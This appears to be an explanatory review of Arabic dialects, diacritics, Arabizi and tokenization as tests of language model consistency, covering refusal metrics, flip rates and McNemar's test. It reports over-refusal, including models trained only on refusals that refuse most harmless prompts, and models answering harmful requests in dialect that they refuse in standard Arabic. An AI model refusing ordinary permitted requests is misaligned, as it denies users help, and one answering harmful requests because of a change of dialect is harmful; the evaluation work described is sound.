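# Arabic dialects, diacritics and scripts as tests of language model consistency and safety

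## How Arabic is written and spoken, and how a language model reads it

Arabic is a Semitic language with some 400 million native speakers. Almost all of them grow up speaking a regional dialect, such as Egyptian or Moroccan. At school they learn Modern Standard Arabic (MSA), the formal language of news, education and official writing. Arabic script omits most short vowels unless the writer adds small marks called diacritics, and many people type Arabic in Latin letters and digits, which is called Arabizi. A user can therefore type the same question to a chatbot in many ways. The chatbot's language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, receives a different string of characters each time. Researchers have begun to test whether models understand, answer and refuse these versions in the same way.

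Here is the question "What should I cook now?" in five versions:

| Version | As typed | Read aloud | Word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSA | ماذا أطبخ الآن؟ | mādhā aṭbukh al-ān | what I-cook now |
| MSA, full diacritics | مَاذَا أَطْبُخُ الْآنَ؟ | mādhā aṭbukhu l-āna | what I-cook now |
| Egyptian | أطبخ إيه دلوقتي؟ | aṭbukh ēh dilwaʾti | I-cook what now |
| Moroccan | شنو نطيب دابا؟ | shnu nṭeyyeb dāba | what I-cook now |
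| Egyptian in Arabizi | atbo5 eh delwa2ty? | aṭbukh ēh dilwaʾti | I-cook what now |

The two MSA rows contain the same sentence, with eight extra marks in the second. Egyptian puts "what" after the verb and uses different words for "what" and "now". Ferguson (1959), in *Diglossia*, listed both among the everyday Egyptian words whose standard Arabic counterparts are quite different. The Moroccan sentence shares no word with the others, and its verb begins with *n-*, which means "I" in Morocco and "we" in MSA. The Arabizi row repeats the Egyptian sentence, using 5 for the *kh* sound and 2 for the glottal stop, a catch in the throat.

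### Roots, patterns and attached particles

Most Arabic words combine a root, usually three consonants with a general meaning, and a pattern, which supplies the vowels and sometimes further consonants. A common textbook example is the root k-t-b, for writing, from which *Statistical Parsing by Machine Learning from a Classical Arabic Treebank* (2015) derives *kataba* (write), *kitāba* (writing), *kātib* (writer), *kitāb* (book) and *maktab* (desk or office). Diab and Habash (2014), in *Natural Language Processing of Arabic and its Dialects*, a tutorial for computational linguists, write the patterns with numbers in place of the root consonants. The pattern 1ā2i3 makes the word for whoever does the action, such as *kātib*, and ma12ū3 makes the word for whatever undergoes it, such as *maktūb*, "written". Root and pattern don't always predict a word's meaning. *Maktūb* is also an ordinary noun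 for a letter sent to someone, and the consonants l-ḥ-m appear in words for meat, for a fierce battle and for welding.

Many plurals work the same way. *YallaMorph* (Reda, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of *lajna* (committee), whose plural *lijān* keeps the consonants and changes the vowels around them. Such plurals are far more common in Arabic than in English, which has only a handful, like "goose" and "geese". *Probabilistic Modelling of Morphologically Rich Languages* (2015) points out that the root is generally not a continuous stretch of the word. In *kitāb*, for example, the long *ā* is a written letter between the *t* and the *b*. A program that builds its units from neighbouring letters will therefore often miss the root that related words share.

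Arabic also attaches to a word much that English writes separately: conjunctions, prepositions, the article, object pronouns. Linguists call these attached particles clitics. The single written word وسيكتبونها, *wa-sa-yaktubūna-hā*, means "and they will write it", and it comes apart like this:

| Piece | Meaning |
|---|---|
| wa- | and |
| sa- | will |
| ya- | third-person subject |
| -ktub- | write |
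| -ūna | the subject is plural |
| -hā | it |

Languages that pack this much grammar into single words are called morphologically rich, and their number of possible words grows very fast. Reda and colleagues start from the dictionary forms of 36,101 Arabic verbs, nouns and adjectives. Inflection alone turns these into as many as 3.6 million forms, and adding clitics raises the maximum to 4.4 billion. Most of these never appear in writing, but even in ordinary text, by Diab and Habash's figures, Arabic needs about 80% as many words as English and uses twice as many different ones. The average Arabic word form is therefore much rarer than the average English one, even before accounting for dialects and spelling.

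### The standard language and the dialects

The split between MSA and the dialects is called diglossia. In Ferguson's definition, a community has diglossia when, in addition to its dialects, it keeps a very different and highly codified variety that carries a respected literature. People learn this variety mainly through formal education and use it for most writing and formal speech, but no part of the community uses it for ordinary conversation. This last condition separates Arabic from a language such as Persian, where the standard resembles what people in Tehran speak at home. Ferguson drew the definition from four cases, including Swiss German, and thought Tamil fit it exactly. *The Generator-Eraser Paradox* (Zaghouani, 2026) still lists both as diglossic.

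Ferguson also described when speakers use each variety. Preachers, members of parliament, lecturers and newsreaders use the formal variety in their work. They use dialect with family, friends and waiters, as do characters in radio soap operas. Using either variety in the wrong setting invites ridicule. He noted that it is normal for someone to read aloud from a newspaper in the formal variety and then discuss the article in dialect.

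In 1959, Ferguson could still list personal letters among the uses of formal Arabic. People now write widely in dialect on social media, but the division between formal and informal Arabic remains. In *Digital diglossia*, Al Hussen and Shormani (2025) classified 10,000 public posts, half from X and half from Facebook, by topic and by variety of Arabic. Topic and variety were associated on both platforms, with a strength of 0.35 on X and 0.50 on Facebook on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (complete association). For political posts, the odds of Modern Standard Arabic were 1.31 times as high on X as on Facebook. Conversations with a chatbot are written but informal, so they don't fit neatly into this division, and evaluators have no good reason to assume that people will write to a chatbot in Modern Standard Arabic.

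Arabic dialects also differ from one another. Diab and Habash distinguish Egyptian, Levantine, Gulf, Iraqi and North African Arabic, among others, and North African covers Moroccan, Algerian and Tunisian. They illustrate the differences with the sentence "Kamel did not buy a new table". MSA has *lam yashtari Kamāl ṭāwilatan jadīdatan*, with a separate word for "not" and case endings on the noun and adjective. Egyptian has *Kamāl mashtarāsh ṭarabēza gidīda*, which drops the case endings, negates the verb by putting *ma-...-sh* around it, and uses a different word for "table". Moroccan uses a third word, *mida*. Levantine uses the MSA word but the Egyptian kind of negation. Speakers also switch between MSA and dialect, sometimes within a sentence. Researchers call this code-mixing, a term that also covers mixing Arabic with English or French.

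The dialects have no official spelling either. Diab and Habash show four ways to write a single Egyptian word, *mabinʾulhalaksh*, "we don't say it to you". Writers may spell the verb as in MSA, with the letter *q* that Cairo no longer pronounces, or as it sounds, and they may or may not put a space after the negation. Computational linguists have designed a common orthography for all the dialects, CODA, so that software can treat such variants as one word. Ordinary users do not write in it. Zaghouani adds that converting text to CODA can destroy information. If a Gulf writer types *chinna* and the software stores *kinna*, the local pronunciation is lost.

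### Diacritics, loose letters and Arabizi

*Do Diacritics Matter?* (Inoue, Alhafni and colleagues, 2026) explains that Arabic script combines letters, which writers always include, with diacritics, which they may leave out. MSA mainly uses nine diacritics. Three stand for the short vowels *a*, *i* and *u*, and a fourth marks the absence of a vowel. Three more add a final *-n* that makes a noun indefinite. The remaining two are the shadda, which doubles a consonant, and a miniature alif, which marks a long *ā* not written with a letter.

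Readers can usually manage without diacritics because the letters already show the long vowels. Diab and Habash imitate the effect in English with "ths is wht an Arbc txt lks lik wth no vwls". But without diacritics, كاتب can be *kātib*, "writer", or *kātab*, "he corresponded with", and the letters w-j-d can be *wajada*, "he found", or *wa-jadd*, "and a grandfather". Diab and Habash count an average of 12.3 possible grammatical analyses per Arabic word. Readers choose one from context, usually without noticing the alternatives.

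The number of diacritics in a text depends mostly on its genre. Inoue and colleagues report that 82.6% of the words in children's books have at least one diacritic, compared with 53.8% in poetry, 5.6% in novels and 1.3% in news. The figure for text written by ChatGPT is 5.3%. A chatbot request with every vowel marked is therefore very unusual, though it is correct Arabic.

The spelling of several letters varies too, and this variation counts as error. The letter alif (ا) can carry a small hamza, the sign for the glottal stop, above or below it (أ, إ), or a wavy line (آ), and people in a hurry type the plain alif for all of them. The question about cooking then becomes ماذا اطبخ الان. Writers also often leave the two dots off the feminine ending ta marbuta (ة), which turns it into an *h* (ه), and off final *ya* (ي). Diab and Habash report a 32% word error rate in a collection of unedited standard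 Arabic, much of it from readers' comments on Al Jazeera's website, that annotators corrected by hand. In an Egyptian sample, 76.8% of the words as typed agreed with CODA. The share rose to 90.5% when the scoring ignored differences in alif and *ya*, so those two letters accounted for more than half of the disagreement.

Arabizi began as "web Arabic" and has conventions but no fixed rules. Its digits stand for sounds that Latin letters lack, and several were chosen because they look like the Arabic letter. The digit 3 resembles a mirrored ع (a consonant from deep in the throat), and 7 resembles ح (a strong, breathy *h*). The digit 2 is the glottal stop, and 6 is the heavy *t* of *ṭāwila*. For the *kh* sound, people write 5, 7', x or plain kh. Diab and Habash quote an Egyptian who typed "ana msh 3aref a2ra elly enta katbo", roughly "I can't read what you've written". In linguists' transliteration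 schemes, each Latin symbol matches exactly one Arabic letter, so a program can restore the original. With Arabizi the program has to guess, because a *t* may be either of two consonants and a vowel may or may not correspond to a letter.

### From letters to tokens

A language model processes text as numbers rather than letters. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into pieces called tokens and replaces each with a number from a fixed list, the vocabulary. Many tokenizers get their vocabulary by byte-pair encoding. This method starts with single characters, counts every pair of neighbours in a large sample of text, joins the most frequent pair into a new unit, and adds that unit to the vocabulary. It then repeats the count with the new unit included, and continues until the vocabulary reaches the size the developers want.

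Suppose the sample consists of four words from the writing family, as they look without diacritics, with A for the letter alif: *ktb* ten times, *ktAb* (book) six times, *mktb* (office) four times and *kAtb* (writer) twice. The most frequent pair is k+t, with 20 occurrences, so *kt* becomes a unit. On the recount the winner is kt+b, with 14, so *ktb* becomes a unit too. If the process stops there, the tokenizer cuts the words as follows:

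| Word | Occurrences | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| ktb | 10 | ktb |
| mktb | 4 | m + ktb |
| ktAb | 6 | kt + A + b |
| kAtb | 2 | k + A + t + b |

All four words contain the same root, but the tokenizer keeps it together only where the three consonants are adjacent. It splits the rarest word into single letters. Diacritics break up even the most common word. With its three short vowels marked, *kataba* is a string of six characters in which *k* and *t* are no longer adjacent, so neither merge applies and the word takes six tokens instead of one.

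Fertility is the average number of tokens per word. It is 2 in the toy sample, where 22 words take 44 tokens. Real vocabularies are far larger, and their contents depend on the text developers used to build them. Of the 200,000 entries in GPT-4o's vocabulary, Inoue and colleagues count 2,127 that consist only of Arabic characters. ALLaM, a model built for Arabic, has 36,797 such entries out of 64,000. A tokenizer can split a character that has no entry of its own into bytes, the units in which computers store text. The tokenizers of Jais, another Arabic-centred family of models, do this to diacritics, so a single vowel mark can take several tokens. Adding diacritics raised fertility in all nine tokenizers that Inoue and colleagues measured.

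Any uncommon spelling is likewise split into several tokens, whether it is a dialect word, an alif without its hamza or a Latin *delwa2ty*. The Arabizi form also shares no tokens with دلوقتي, the same word in Arabic letters, so a model can only learn that the two are equivalent from text in which people used both. A model can learn to put the pieces of a word back together, so a high token count does not by itself mean that it misunderstands the word, but how often it succeeds has to be measured.

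### Safety training and refusal

After its first training on raw text, a model will continue almost any text, including a harmful request. Developers then train it further on sample requests with good responses, and on judgments by people or other models about which of two responses is better. The part of this training that deals with harm, called safety training, teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests while still helping with harmless ones. Even so, the model may answer a dangerous request or refuse a harmless one. Because safety training relies on examples, a model that has learned to refuse a request in English or MSA won't necessarily refuse it in Moroccan Arabic or Arabizi. A test may produce many thousands of responses, so researchers often use a second language model, called a judge model, to label each one as safe, unsafe or a refusal. The judge has its own tokenizer and training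 data, so a dialect or an unusual spelling can mislead it too.

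## What counts as consistent behaviour

A model behaves consistently across two versions of a request if it makes the same decision about both. Let x be a prompt and t(x) a rewrite that keeps its meaning, such as a translation from MSA into Egyptian. Let D(x) be the model's decision on x, in the simplest case to refuse or to answer. The model's consistency is then

C = P( D(x) = D(t(x)) ),

the probability that the two decisions match, taken over the prompts in the test and the randomness in the model's responses. The remainder, 1 − C, is the flip rate. In a test with paired prompts, it is the share of discordant pairs.

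Studies of factual questions often compare more than one answer per prompt. *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?* (2025) uses RankC, a measure from 2023 that compares the model's top five candidate answers in two languages. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, compare the whole distribution of responses. They compare the model's direct answers to a prompt with those it gives when the prompt is translated into a second language and its answers are translated back. Under their definition, the model is consistent on that prompt if the two distributions differ by no more than a tolerance ε, after an adjustment for the randomness that translation adds. The same must hold for prompts that start in the second language.

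All these definitions must allow for a model responding differently to the same prompt. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) put 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, 20 times each, with varying amounts of randomness. Responses were labelled as refusal, partial compliance or compliance, and 18–28% of the prompts, depending on the model, received at least two different labels. With the randomness setting at zero, 5–12% still did so over five runs. Two runs would show fewer changes, but still some. Suppose a model refuses a prompt 90% of the time in MSA and 90% of the time in dialect. Two independent responses then match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so 18% of such pairs flip even though the choice of variety has no effect. An evaluator who wants to attribute flips to the dialect should therefore also send the MSA version twice, and measure how much higher the flip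 rate is between MSA and dialect than between the two MSA responses.

### Equal refusal rates, different decisions

Take 1,000 paired prompts, each in MSA and in a dialect, and a model that responds as follows:

| | Refuses in dialect | Answers in dialect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses in MSA | 700 | 100 | 800 |
| Answers in MSA | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The refusal rate is 80% in both varieties, yet the model decides differently on 200 of the 1,000 pairs, a flip rate of 20%. This is only moderately better than the 32% expected if the decisions in the two varieties were independent. Comparing the average refusal rates can't reveal this, because they are compatible with any flip rate from 0 to 40%. Flips in opposite directions also cancel out in Dialect Shift, a measure in *SalamahBench* by Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026), because it is the change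 in the average unsafe-response rate from MSA to dialect.

A model can be highly consistent without being good. One that refuses everything has C = 1, and so does one that answers everything. Training can easily produce the first kind by accident. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) trained five models only on examples of refusal. Within 30 training steps, all five were refusing more than 80% of harmless prompts.

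Consistency is different from accuracy, but the two are related. Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, note that a perfectly accurate model is necessarily perfectly consistent, so any gain in accuracy tends to raise consistency. To test whether a new method improves consistency beyond this effect, they sort pairs of answers into three groups: both right, one right, and both wrong. They calculate how consistent the new method would be if it kept the old method's rate of agreement within each group, then compare this with the agreement they observe. Having a model reason about factual questions in many languages and combine the results made it 6 points more consistent than its gain in accuracy predicted. Consistency can exceed the prediction because two wrong answers to a factual question may agree or differ, for example by naming the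 same wrong city or two different ones. This can't happen when the model's only choice is to refuse or answer, because if it should refuse both versions of a request, its decisions differ exactly when one is right and the other is wrong.

Robustness to attack concerns the worst case, because an attacker can try many rewrites and needs only one that works. C instead averages over the rewrites in the test, ideally ones that ordinary users would type. The more versions a measure requires to agree, the closer it comes to the worst case and the worse its results look. For *IndicSafe* (2026), Pattnayak and Chowdhuri had native speakers translate 500 prompts into 12 South Asian languages. They counted a prompt as consistent for a model only if the responses in all 12 languages received the same label (safe, unsafe, refusal or ambiguous). Only 12.8% of prompts passed. But about 12% would pass if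 each response independently had an 84% chance of receiving the prompt's usual label, so the result is compatible with fairly high agreement between any two languages. The measure also counts a switch from a safe answer to a refusal as a disagreement, so the share of prompts that failed isn't a rate of safety failures.

Consistency across versions of a prompt does not guarantee fairness between groups of people. A model could respond in the same way to every MSA prompt and its Moroccan counterpart and still serve Moroccans badly, for instance because it answers questions about Moroccan law poorly in every variety of Arabic.

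### Refusals and unsafe answers

Three rates describe how a model behaves within one variety:

- B = P(refusal | harmless prompt), the benign refusal rate
- H = P(refusal | harmful prompt), the harmful-prompt refusal rate
- U = P(unsafe response | harmful prompt), the unsafe-response rate

A model that refuses every request gets a perfect H of 100% and a perfect U of 0. Only its B of 100% shows that it also refuses harmless questions. B doesn't measure the quality of the answers, so it stays low for a model that misreads a harmless question in Moroccan Arabic and replies with nonsense instead of refusing.

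1 − H can differ from the rate of harm, because a response that does not effectively refuse may still be harmless. In a sample that Zbib and colleagues checked by hand, 44 responses to harmful prompts were not effective refusals. Of these, 25 were harmful, 9 were mixed or leaky refusals, 6 were confused or irrelevant, and 4 steered the user somewhere safe. H and U can also overlap, because a response may open with a refusal and then supply the harmful content. *Lost in Translation?* (2026) allows for this by having the judge model assess separately whether each response refuses and whether it is harmful.

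U has a different weakness, because a model that doesn't understand a harmful request is less able to give a harmful answer. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) reports that the average rate of harmful answers from four smaller models fell from 64.3% in English to 52.7% across four lower-resource languages. In a separate comprehension test, the same models recovered the goal of 99.2% of the English requests but only 10.0–48.4% in the other languages. Poor comprehension may well explain at least part of the fall, although the two tests used different outputs and so establish only an association.

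The unsafe-response rate also depends on the denominator. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports unsafe responses both as a share of all harmful prompts (U) and as a share of the prompts the model did not refuse. If a model refuses 80 of 100 harmful prompts and gives unsafe answers to 10, the first figure is 10% and the second is 50%. The paper also reports a comprehension rate, the share of prompts the model understood, and treats a low unsafe-response rate as ambiguous without it.

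Flip rates should also be calculated separately for harmful and harmless prompts. A model that refuses a harmful request in MSA but fulfils it in dialect has a gap in its safety training. If it answers a harmless question in MSA but refuses it in dialect, it denies an ordinary user help.

### McNemar's test

Suppose a model refuses more often in MSA than in dialect. McNemar's test gives the probability that a difference at least this large would arise by chance. It uses only the discordant pairs, since a pair with two identical decisions doesn't favour either variety. Let b be the number of pairs in which the model refuses only the MSA version, c the number in which it refuses only the dialect version, and n = b + c. If variety has no effect on the refusal rate, each discordant pair is equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. The exact two-sided p-value, in the form that Fagerland,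 Lydersen and Laake (2013) give in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, is

p = 2 × [ C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,m) ] / 2ⁿ,

where m is the smaller of b and c, and C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k pairs out of n. If b = c, p is 1.

For a given number n of discordant pairs, p is smallest when they all fall on one side. Then m = 0, the bracket equals 1, and p = 2/2ⁿ. Five discordant pairs give 2/32 = 0.0625, and six give 2/64 ≈ 0.031. The exact test therefore needs at least six discordant pairs to give a p-value below the customary threshold of 0.05, however many pairs the evaluator tested in total.

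Fagerland and colleagues consider the exact test too cautious. In their calculations, its false alarm rate was barely above 3% even with 100 pairs, although the threshold permits 5%. They recommend a variant called mid-p, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value whenever b and c differ. Five pairs on one side then give 0.031, so five are enough. The mid-p test's false alarm rate stayed within 5% in all 9,595 scenarios they examined. The choice of variant can also matter in large tests. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compares two models whose scores on the same 10,042 questions differ by 0.46 percentage points. The usual approximate version of McNemar's test gives p = .049 and the exact version gives .054, so evaluators should choose a version before they see the results.

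McNemar's test compares the two refusal rates, so it does not measure consistency. In the table above, b and c are both 100, so p = 1, although a fifth of the decisions differ. If the 200 discordant pairs split 120 to 80 instead, the refusal rates would be 82% and 78% and p would drop below .01, but the flip rate would still be 20%. A study of consistency therefore has to report the flip rate alongside the test.

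### When two versions mean the same

Everything so far assumes that t(x) keeps the meaning of x, which is often hard to guarantee in Arabic. Without diacritics, حمام can be *ḥamām*, "pigeons", or *ḥammām*, "bathroom". A question about how to clean the حمام is almost certainly about the bathroom, and adding the shadda that doubles the *m* confirms that reading. Marking the word as "pigeons" would produce a different question. So a version with diacritics counts as equivalent only if competent readers would have understood the bare version the same way. If they would, but the model answers the bare version as a question about pigeons, the inconsistency is a failure of the model. If readers disagree about what the bare version means, the pair doesn't belong in the test.

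This also limits how far the definition by Liu and colleagues applies here. They prove that the ideal result of their training method is perfectly consistent, assuming the two translations exactly undo each other. Neither removing diacritics nor converting Arabizi can be undone with certainty, so part of any measured difference may come from the conversion.

Identical spelling doesn't guarantee identical meaning either. *OSACT4 Shared Task on Offensive Language Detection* (2020) gives the example of عافية, *ʿāfiya*, which means "health" in Gulf, Egyptian, Iraqi and Levantine Arabic but can also mean "fire" in Morocco. Levantine speakers thank people by saying "may God give you *ʿāfiya*", which a Moroccan can hear as a curse. A model is therefore correct if it interprets the phrase as polite in a Levantine message and hostile in a Moroccan one. The Moroccan equivalent of the Levantine phrase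 is whatever Moroccans say to thank someone, even if the two share no words.

Test sets contain some faulty pairs. Two annotators checked a sample of the automatic rewrites that Zbib and colleagues used, and judged that 2 of the 30 Arabizi rewrites were invalid or changed the meaning. At that rate, bad rewrites alone could add several percentage points to a flip rate.

### Whether the model should ever treat versions differently

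Even a faithful rewrite of a prompt can change what the model infers about the user. In *Implicit Personalization in Language Models*, Jin, Heil and colleagues (2024) give the example "What color is a football?" The spelling "color" suggests an American, who would mean a brown ball, while "colour" suggests someone who means a black and white one. They define implicit personalization as the causal effect of the user's inferred background on the distribution of responses when the content of the question stays fixed. They can't set the inferred background directly, so they rewrite the prompt in the other group's style and compare the paired responses. A dialect test has the same design, but the researchers don't assume that a difference is bad. They ask whether the tailored answer serves people better, whether it breaks a law, and whether people would accept it if they knew about it.

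The case for treating users identically is strongest where their background has no bearing on the right answer. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) took real chatbot conversations from 1,396 people and added the same questions about symptoms, legal rights, benefits and salaries to the end of each. A doctor had confirmed that the medical answers should not depend on who was asking, but Llama 3 answered just under half of the medical questions differently for Black and White users. This figure probably exaggerates how common the problem is, because the researchers picked the medical questions on which the model was least certain. The earlier conversations also differed in topic, not just style. Even so, the model's medical advice should not have varied at all. Arabic speakers learn MSA at school, so a model that helps more readily in MSA favours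 those with more schooling.

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), however, argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that identical treatment is sometimes a mistake. Under US law, an employer who bans headgear may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap. Of 37 fairness benchmarks they reviewed, 32 rewarded models for ignoring group differences. They propose two measures: how often a model makes a distinction when it should, and how well it limits distinctions to those cases. Arabic speakers ask many questions whose answers depend on location, such as which number to call for an ambulance. Writing the question in Moroccan Arabic is some evidence that the user needs the Moroccan number.

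Dialect is weak evidence of a user's location, though. Wang and colleagues name the groups in their questions outright, whereas a dialect only hints at where someone grew up, and a speaker of Moroccan Arabic may well live in Brussels. When a user asks for an ambulance number, the model should ask which country they are in or give the numbers for several countries. Evaluators can also remove the ambiguity by stating the country in both versions of the prompt. If the answers still differ in substance, location cannot justify the difference. Norms about what is harmful may vary by region too, but a dialect is an equally poor guide to which norms apply.

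Evaluators should score the variety of Arabic used in a reply separately from the decision to help and from the facts, steps and warnings in the answer, because more than one choice of variety can be reasonable. Someone who writes in Egyptian may want an Egyptian reply, or may find MSA more natural for written information and an imitation of their dialect faintly ridiculous. Liu and colleagues already make this separation in their definition, because they translate the answers back before comparing them. The separation is not perfect. Some people type Arabizi because they have no Arabic keyboard to hand, but others do so because they read Arabic script slowly or not at all, and a correct answer in Arabic letters may be little help to them.

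## Word structure and tokenization

When a model does worse in Arabic than in English, or answers two versions of an Arabic question differently, researchers often suspect the tokenizer. The argument goes like this:

1. Developers build the vocabulary from text that contains little Arabic, so few of its entries are Arabic words or parts of words.
2. The tokenizer therefore cuts Arabic words into many short pieces, at points that have nothing to do with grammar.
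3. Related words then share few tokens, and what the model learns about one of them does little for the others.
4. The model ends up with weaker and less stable representations of Arabic. It makes more mistakes, and a change of spelling or dialect can change its answer.

Each of these claims can be true without the next, so they need separate evidence.

### Token counts

Older tokenizers split Arabic words into many small pieces. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026) shows GPT-2's English-trained tokenizer splitting a single word, meaning "and they will recognize it", into eleven tokens. Llama 3.1's tokenizer splits the same word into larger pieces. In *Morphemes Without Borders*, Alakeel, Qwaider and colleagues (2026) ran seven tokenizers over about 290,000 words of MSA and 128,000 words of Egyptian. GPT-4's tokenizer produced 4.01 tokens per MSA word, while the newer GPT-4o tokenizer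 produced 1.76.

Tokens per word exaggerates the gap between Arabic and English, because Arabic packs more into each word. The eleven-token Arabic word for "and they will recognize it" corresponds to five English words, so even if each of those is a single token, the ratio is 11 to 5 rather than 11 to 1. The same correction applies to averages. *Cross-Lingual Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models for Arabic Medical Tasks* (Abouzahir, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared exam questions in MSA with English translations. Most of the models used about 2.4 tokens per word in Arabic and 1.5–1.6 in English, a ratio of roughly 1.5. If Arabic needs about 80% as many words as English, as Diab and Habash estimate, an Arabic question takes only 1.2–1.3 times as many tokens as its translation.

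To compare languages fairly, *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) counts the tokens in translations of the same sentences into 111 languages, using the Qwen3-30B tokenizer. Hindi takes more than four times as many tokens as English. Odia, a language of eastern India, takes about ten times as many, although its sentences have a similar number of characters. The estimate for Arabic is small by comparison, though it comes from other tokenizers. The extra tokens still cost money, since providers charge by the token. They also slow the model down and use up the limited length of text it can process at once.

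A language may need many tokens per word because of how the tokenizer splits text, as well as because it makes up little of the training text. Before merging anything, a tokenizer uses a fixed rule to split text into rough words. In many tokenizers, this rule accepts letters but not the combining marks that some scripts use for vowels. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) compares two tokenizers that differ only in this rule. Nepali took 4.78 tokens per word with the letters-only rule and 1.58 when the rule also accepted marks. Under the letters-only rule, raising Nepali's share of the training text from 5% to 95% changed the count by only 1.7%. Arabic diacritics are also combining marks, so the rule affects Arabic written with vowel marks but not the usual spelling without them.

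An unfamiliar alphabet does not fully explain why some languages need more tokens per word. *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (Ovcharov, 2026) compares tokenizers on parallel text. According to a summary in *The African Language Tax* (2026), English needs about 1.2 tokens per word, while Greek and Maltese need the most, about 3.1, even though Maltese, which descends from Arabic, uses Latin letters.

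Some models, such as ByT5, work on raw bytes instead of using a tokenizer of this kind. Ovcharov says this removes the disparity between languages but makes sequences longer. For Arabic, the disparity is only roughly removed, because an Arabic letter takes two bytes in the usual encoding and a plain Latin letter takes one, though Arabic makes up some of the difference by leaving out most vowels.

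### Where the cuts fall

Alakeel and colleagues also checked the cuts against corpora in which linguists had divided every word into prefixes, stems and suffixes. They then tested whether the models could form Arabic words. The table gives their main results, with the columns on cuts referring to MSA:

| Model | Tokens per word | Cuts that fall on a true boundary | True boundaries found | Words formed correctly, real roots | Words formed correctly, invented roots |
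|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.76 | 18% | 17% | 97% | 97% |
| GPT-4 | 4.01 | 23% | 85% | 95% | 92% |
| ALLaM | 1.24 | 18% | 6% | 67% | 20% |
| Fanar | 1.91 | 18% | 21% | 57% | 52% |
| Cohere | 1.92 | 19% | 22% | 44% | 29% |
| Qwen3 | 2.11 | 24% | 33% | 43% | 30% |
| Llama 3 | 2.15 | 19% | 27% | 26% | 10% |

Only 18–24% of the tokenizers' cuts fall on a true boundary, about what chance would give. A five-letter word has four places for a cut, and the MSA words have 0.8 true boundaries on average, so a random cut in a word of that length would hit one 20% of the time. GPT-4's tokenizer cuts at 85% of the true boundaries, but only because it cuts almost everywhere. ALLaM's leaves most words whole and so cuts at hardly any of them. The claim that tokenizers cut Arabic at arbitrary points is therefore well supported, even for a model built for Arabic. High token counts don't explain the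 misplaced cuts, because Farasa, a program designed to segment Arabic, puts 99% of its cuts on a true boundary while producing 1.74 pieces per word, slightly fewer than GPT-4o's tokenizer.

The word-formation test gave each model a root and a pattern to combine. For example, the root th-m-r in the pattern *fiʿāl* gives *thimār*, "fruits". The test had 130 combinations with real roots and 100 with roots the researchers invented so that a model could not succeed by recalling a memorized word. An answer counted as correct if the right form appeared anywhere in it.

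GPT-4 formed 92% of the invented words correctly, although its tokenizer splits words into the smallest pieces. GPT-4o did even better, although its tokenizer splits words no more accurately than ALLaM's. ALLaM formed 67% of words correctly from real roots but only 20% from invented ones. When prompted for the invented word *nifāgh*, it produced the real word *nāfiʿ*, "useful". Alakeel and colleagues conclude that tokens that match word structure are neither necessary nor sufficient for forming words productively.

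The claim that tokens need not match the boundaries between word parts is well supported, since two models succeeded without such a match. The evidence that a match is not sufficient for success is much weaker, because none of the seven tokenizers matched the boundaries well. ALLaM's tokenizer does score high on a different measure, keeping 84% of prefixes, stems and suffixes intact within a single token, against 33% for GPT-4's, but only because it rarely splits words. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of tokenizers from other differences between the models. The five models not from OpenAI have only 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), and the researchers acknowledge that skill at following instructions may have driven the results.

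### A tokenizer that respects word parts

The Qatar Computing Research Institute (QCRI) designed a tokenizer, MorphBPE, on the opposite assumption, that the match does matter. *Fanar* (Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025), a report on the institute's Arabic models, describes how it works. A program first divides the training text into prefixes, stems and suffixes. Byte-pair encoding then proceeds as usual, except that it may not merge characters across these divisions. For example, in *wktb* ("and he wrote", without its vowels), ordinary byte-pair encoding may join *w* and *k* if the pair is frequent, which breaks up the root *ktb*. When counting pairs, MorphBPE treats *w-* as a separate piece, so only the letters of *ktb* can merge with one another.

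This restriction applies only while the vocabulary is being built. The finished tokenizer isn't given the divisions in a user's message, so if it has learned to join *w* and *k* from a word like *wakīl* (agent), where both letters belong to the stem, it may still join them in *wktb*. MorphBPE also doesn't reunite a root that other letters interrupt, so *ktb* and *kAtb* (writer) remain different strings.

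*MorphBPE* (Asgari, El Kheir and Sadraei Javaheri, 2025) tested whether words that share a part also share a token, and vice versa. On a scale from 0 to 1, Arabic scored 0.00 with ordinary byte-pair encoding and 0.66 with MorphBPE. Hungarian rose from 0.13 to 0.87 and Russian from 0.07 to 0.45. The scores come from small samples of word pairs and vary a good deal between samples, but the differences are large and support the claim that ordinary tokenizers give related words few tokens in common.

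The same researchers trained models of 300 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch with each tokenizer, keeping the vocabulary size and training settings the same. The models with MorphBPE predicted text better. Shorter tokens are easier to predict, which could have produced this result by itself, but *MorphBPE* (Asgari, El Kheir and colleagues, 2026), the later published version, reports that the tokens were not materially shorter. It also reports significantly better reading comprehension in Arabic and Russian. Because only the tokenizer differed, this is good evidence that where words are cut can affect accuracy, at least in very small models. Larger models train on far more text and may learn to make up for bad cuts, as GPT-4 seems to have done.

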